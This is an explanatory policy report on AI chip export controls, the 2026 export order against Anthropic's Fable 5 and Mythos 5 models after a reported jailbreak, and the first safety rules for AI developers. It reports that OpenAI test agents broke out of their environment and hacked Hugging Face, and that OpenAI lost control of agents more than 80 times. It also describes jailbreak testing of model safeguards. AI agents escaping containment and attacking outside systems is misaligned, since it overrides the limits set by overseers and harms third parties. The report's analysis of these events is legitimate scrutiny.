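China's first countermeasures were narrow. In May 2023 it barred the American memory chip maker Micron from some infrastructure projects after a security review that CSIS calls dubious. CSIS thinks the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The ban cannot explain much of the fall, because the financial year ended only about three months later and memory prices had slumped worldwide. China also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and then of graphite, which is used in batteries.

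The Biden administration widened the chip controls again in December 2024, and China retaliated by banning shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

China's controls on rare earths gave it more leverage. These metals are used in magnets for electric motors and weapons. China refines 91% of the world's supply of the kinds used in magnets, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The first controls, in April 2025, covered seven of the metals and came two days after new American tariffs, so they are hard to attribute to the chip rules. The second set is easier to link to those rules, because China announced it on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended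 its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. It also applied to foreign companies that used Chinese materials, much as American rules apply to foreign products with American parts.

Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China would suspend the October controls for a year, and the United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule for the same period, according to News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit*. The retaliation had thus led the United States to pause one of its own export controls temporarily.

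The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended its part to 10 January 2027, and it later extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. The United States extended some of its own trade concessions. China's extensions were for two months, much shorter than the original year. Neither side is satisfied. American officials say China has yet to deliver fully on rare earths, and China has threatened new countermeasures over the latest chip rule.

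### What prompted each revision

Some revisions closed a gap that the evidence had revealed, while others followed trade talks. The table gives the main changes in order.

| Change | What prompted it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter limits, licences for 43 countries | Chips designed around the limits, transshipment | In force |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | Diversion, and concern about where AI computing power would be built | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |
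| January 2025: checks by chip factories | Processors that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
| April 2025: H20 restricted | A useful chip just under the limits | Reversed in July 2025 |
| September 2025: subsidiaries of listed companies | Listed companies buying through subsidiaries | Suspended in November 2025 under the truce |
| January 2026: case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Sales revenue and relations with China | In force, few sales |
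| November 2026: remote access | Rented chips, and the Megaspeed scandal | In force, effects unknown |

### January 2025: a rule for the whole world

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control where advanced AI chips went worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap on total computing power, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). A company from this middle group that met strict security conditions could get a separate allowance more than six times its country's cap.

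A cap on each country's chip imports would have limited smuggling even when officials could not detect it, because a country would have had fewer chips to pass on. But it would also have restricted the supply to dozens of countries that nobody had accused of wrongdoing, and given them a reason to look for other suppliers.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The rule never operated, so there is no evidence on its costs or benefits. The administration also published warnings about customers who might divert chips, and told data centres to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of military use. BIS had identified the problem of rented chips 18 months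 before it issued a rule on it.

A less famous rule from the same week responded to Huawei's use of shell companies to order processors from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for factories that make and package chips for other companies. These factories must now presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder for customers to hide what they are buying.

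### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, a chip designed to fall just under the 2023 limits, to China. This was a reasonable correction of the earlier rule. In July the government reversed the decision and promised to grant licences, although no new evidence about the H20's risks had appeared in those three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and the government later asked for 15% of the revenue from the sales.

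In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (more than three times the 2022 limit) and faster memory. The government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials would consider applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

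The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, take account of earlier side effects. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to keep banned users from renting the chips remotely. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. That cap is generous, since China would have received a third of the H200s going to the two countries if Nvidia had reached it.

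Sales were far below the cap. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them. It also said it did not know whether China would let the chips in. Beijing was pressing its companies to buy domestic chips. There is no public total for later shipments, but in November Singh described Nvidia as having lost access to the Chinese market. That month, while Huang was out of his job, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s to China.

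The episode only weakly supports Huang's argument that American sales would keep China dependent. The United States allowed sales of a better chip than the H20, and China's government still preferred to do without most of them. The approvals may have come too late, after Beijing had decided not to rely on Nvidia.

### The subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List originally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could create or buy a subsidiary and order through it. The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). Six weeks later, under the truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". The American concessions that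 The National reports were extended that day concern shipping and tariffs, so the status of the Affiliates Rule is unclear.

The truce also affected the list itself, which for a year depended more on trade relations than on the evidence. According to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*, Commerce added no company to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision in November 2026. The article also cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, had decided against listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

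### November 2026: a limit on rented computing power

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or the other countries under arms embargoes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of roughly 40,000 each, so about 300 would reach the limit.

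That limit is low for training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model total 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 needed about 10^25 operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take more than a year to train the model.

The limit is less of an obstacle to running existing models. It applies to the total computing power that all restricted customers use at one data centre, or at several that share their work "as a unified whole". A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected centres, if no other restricted customers used those centres. This would be awkward for training one large model but good enough for answering users' questions.

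The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to provide more than the limit to restricted customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that it exceeds the limit. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

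Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips' use, although American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. This fills the gap left by the 2023 list of countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify how BIS will decide applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies and hears nothing within 90 days.

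BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It had previously said that its rules did not cover computing services, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. A data-centre operator that sued could cite both BIS's earlier statement and its support for the bill.

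The new rule could also eventually lead data centres to avoid American parts. It applies to American items inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The same feature of the munitions rules led European companies to design satellites without American parts. Data centres cannot do the same for now because Huawei cannot even meet demand in China, but they may be able to if its output grows.

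The evidence explains the rule's content fairly well, and the scandal is the most likely reason for its timing. The gap was real, and the Institute for Progress had quantified it. But BIS had known about rented chips since at least May 2025 and had addressed them only through guidance. The rule appeared four days after Huang resigned, while Commerce was under attack over Megaspeed, and BIS's announcement described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

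Trade negotiations could still undo the rule. China says it violates the two presidents' agreement. Trump has suggested that Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before the data centres' deadline, so the two governments will be negotiating again before anyone can measure the rule's effects.

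## What happened when two AI models were placed under export control?

The Commerce Department applied export law to the use of AI models over the internet five months before BIS limited how much computing power Chinese firms could rent abroad. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its two newest models. By that night no customer could use them. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

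Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that in April the company had shared an earlier Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find security flaws in software made it too risky to distribute widely. Mythos 5 was likewise meant only for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public. Its safeguards passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and were all that kept the public from using Fable 5's full hacking ability.

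### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

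Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required an "individually-validated license" for any export or transfer of the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

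Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Asking for a passport at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into their internal tools and automated systems, so a foreign employee of an American firm could use Fable 5 without logging in to it.

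Officials may have wanted the worldwide shutdown. If Sacks is right, they had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 unless it could fix the problem, and the letter led to that withdrawal. If the licence rule had worked exactly as written, an American criminal could still have used the same jailbreak.

### A private letter with the force of a rule

Export controls are normally public, but BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

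Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

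Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export. The rule on deemed exports, which covers foreigners inside the United States, requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts the department will argue that access amounts to a release, because users can train a copy on a model's answers. The essay calls this argument unconvincing because the same rule excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from them.

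The order also went much further than the regulation behind it. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls it unprecedented to use that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned the department's procedure. They wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, that the 2018 act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said is-informed letters do not require the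 sign-off that licence applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His explanation accounts for the use of the military-intelligence regulation, but it does not clearly justify the procedure for the emerging-technology ground, which the members had asked about.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal case, though he wrote before the letter became public. He considered the authority plausible because model weights are clearly technology and some dangerous answers might be too. But to justify blocking all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

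No court had ruled on the order when it ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down, but the order's withdrawal a week later may have left the court with nothing to decide.

### How serious was the flaw?

Lutnick said he worried that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told the House that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

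Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It suspected that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the government's standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, but that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

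If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave a Chinese spy agency nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic was testing its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter dated 14 June, and more than 120 had soon signed, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories knew the subject, though some worked for companies that used Mythos, such as Nvidia.

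The government's best argument is that Anthropic itself had considered this class of model too dangerous for wide release. Officials therefore had reason to worry about any way around the safeguards, however minor those particular flaws were. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot determine whether a narrow jailbreak makes a dangerous one more likely.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. However, the government soon asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

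### What users and allies lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The model was three days old, so that number probably counts everyone who could have used it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. But a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome reported in *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a software project stopped "in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate at the work. No one has published an estimate of the total cost.

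Customers also had little legal protection. Spencer Fane explains that many contracts give customers credits for short outages and a right to end the contract after long ones, but that an 18-day suspension by government order fit neither category.

The order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix security flaws, and losing it could have made their systems less safe. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the order "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities but doesn't measure the loss.

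Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that allies can no longer treat access to leading American models as secure. Because few countries could afford to build their own, the paper recommends negotiating guarantees of access, pooling computing resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a backup. Chinese companies now lead in releasing open-weight models, so a control meant to keep American AI from China could push allies towards Chinese AI, a displacement like the one the satellite rules caused. But the paper is a draft by two British academics and has not been peer reviewed, and its recommendations are not evidence that any government has changed its plans.

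### How the order was lifted

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for organisations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. More than 100 American institutions regained access, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026).

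The exemption did not mention Fable 5. For four days, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, but the public could not use Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than it trusted the safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

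Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption to users continued after the order ended.

### Was there a security gain?

The filter is the only measured improvement, and the measurement comes from Anthropic. It blocked one way to get abilities that, according to the company, other models already offered. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, the gain was probably small. The reported finding is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, because he named CAISI when lawmakers asked who had assessed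 the risk.

The commitments could matter more than the filter if testers find a serious flaw before a release. But Anthropic was already working with government testers before the order, so only the additional cooperation is a gain.

A test of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, suggests that limiting access to the best American models could still be worthwhile in principle. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks in July that involved exploiting known software flaws. It never achieved the most serious result, which the best closed models achieved in about 20 of the tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison roughly indicates how much a complete jailbreak would help an attacker. It does not show that the Amazon technique helped nearly as much.

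Much of the record remains secret. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments have not been disclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he gave no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal. Fox Business could not establish what had changed the government's assessment (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

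### After the withdrawal

The export controls quickly affected how another company released its models. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI said it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, which it described as a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary pre-release testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. Testing is less voluntary if a company that declines may receive a letter like Anthropic's.

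The general rule that BIS issued in November 2026 covers remote access to chips, not to models. It also deleted an unenforced control on model weights left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Mayer Brown had suggested that the department publish technical limits for models of concern, so that every developer would know when a licence might be needed, but the November rule contains no such limits.

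The four members of Congress had also asked whether the department had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other AI developers. Because the letters are private, the public would normally learn of another one only if the company or an official disclosed it.

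## What have the first safety rules for AI developers done so far?

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with an order based on unpublished criteria. Other safety rules for AI developers specify in advance what a company must do and when. Some of these rules are laws, but the earliest ones still in use are promises that companies wrote for themselves.

### Promises with a trigger

In a company safety framework, an AI developer lists the dangers it worries about, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and defines levels of ability for each. It tests its models against those levels while building them. If a model reaches a level, the developer commits to having the matching safeguards in place before going further.

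Anthropic published an early safety framework in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks.

The precautions place little burden on a company until a model is dangerous enough to need them. But the company defines the danger levels, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the framework. Anthropic's framework changed at least one product. In May 2025 the company added tighter security and filters against questions about biological weapons to its Claude Opus 4 model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them. Anthropic never announced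 a pause under the pledge.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical, the higher of its two levels. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in Astra, a coming model. It had begun to tighten security during Astra's development, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

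On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model, but it limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

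When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. That is an improvement if the tests resemble real attacks, but an attacker can try again. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors for misuse and limits high-risk accounts. The true figure could therefore be much lower, but people outside the company can't calculate it from the refusal rate alone.

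OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security, for misuse and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It gave no figure for how often this happens.

The framework worked as written, since the rating came with stronger safeguards and restricted access, but OpenAI might have taken the same steps without it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of this only a week later, and then paused new model training for two weeks to improve its internal safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). That incident would have given OpenAI reason to be careful with a model that was better at hacking, even without a framework.

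OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model still rated Critical, the highest danger level, after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, even a model at that level could be released if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and published risk reports, and provides for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic would now hold back a model for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its rivals.

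Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic had also hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, which had not happened. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

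Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters only when it is hard to keep. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors, and a promise that lapses when they catch up does little to constrain the company when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

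Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause would do little if its rivals continued. Nobody knows whether they would have, because no company tried pausing. Outsiders may also learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old pledge. But anyone can see whether a company has paused, while it can claim progress on a roadmap in many ways. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

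Competition had already weakened OpenAI's commitments. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If two leading companies each make their precautions depend on the other's, one careless release can lead both to relax them. The best-documented pause so far, which lasted two weeks at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, followed an accident rather than a test result.

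### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required developers to report to the government. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed this rule under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from companies. The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

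The White House said in January 2024 that it had used this power to compel reports. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The value of the reporting duty is hard to judge because the reports were confidential. Officials may have learned a lot about a few companies' plans, but no public account shows how they used that information. By most outside estimates, few if any models released before 2025 reached the duty's threshold of 10^26 training operations, so it applied mainly to models still in preparation. The duty ended around the time developers began releasing models above the threshold. Its most visible legacy is that California adopted the same threshold.

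### Europe's first questions

The EU AI Act sets its strictest model requirements for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, about these models. They must also test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

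In May 2026 European officials still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to a model specialised in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since August the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

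The office first used these powers in late August, when it sent two sets of legally binding questions. The first set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That number is the closest figure to a public compliance count, but it concerns copyright and transparency more than catastrophe. Some of the companies may not be in breach, because developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

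Companies answered the safety questions, and in November the office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give a full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she suggested that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026), which would mean they could not report every incident.

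Some press accounts in October, including *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), called the questions an investigation. In November, Virkkunen described investigations only as a possible next step. By late November, the AI Office had announced no fine and no finding that a developer had broken the rules for AI models.

There is also no published count of complaints. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously.

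### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*). If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

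Developers must also publish a report with each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of any large developer's revenue.

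California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence as much as to prevent harm. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own precautions and has government bodies check their claims. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to the state's emergency office, Anthropic or OpenAI.

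The public has so far seen the companies' documents but little of how compliance is checked. The emergency office's first report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and there will be no official count before then. Individual incident reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office can share them with the governor and legislature but may remove sensitive details. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

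A watchdog group made the first public accusation within six weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra protection against the model acting on its own. OpenAI answered that this requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. No authority has publicly settled the matter.

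The dispute shows how SB 53 turns a company's wording into a legal obligation. This gives outsiders something to enforce, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after the law took effect. The company gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the law influenced the decision.

California said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a reportable incident depends mostly on death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blamed this gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047.

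On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models, or to give up profits, could matter far more. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes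 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

### Thresholds that age

A threshold for training computation is practical because developers can tell before training starts whether a rule will apply. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and the threshold becomes less accurate over time. Leading developers use more computation every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Better methods also produce the same abilities with less computation.

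Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a new developer could reach it without coming under California's SB 53. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 used about 10^25 operations, which is already near the European threshold but only a tenth of California's. It is far weaker than the best models, so the difference between the two thresholds matters little yet.

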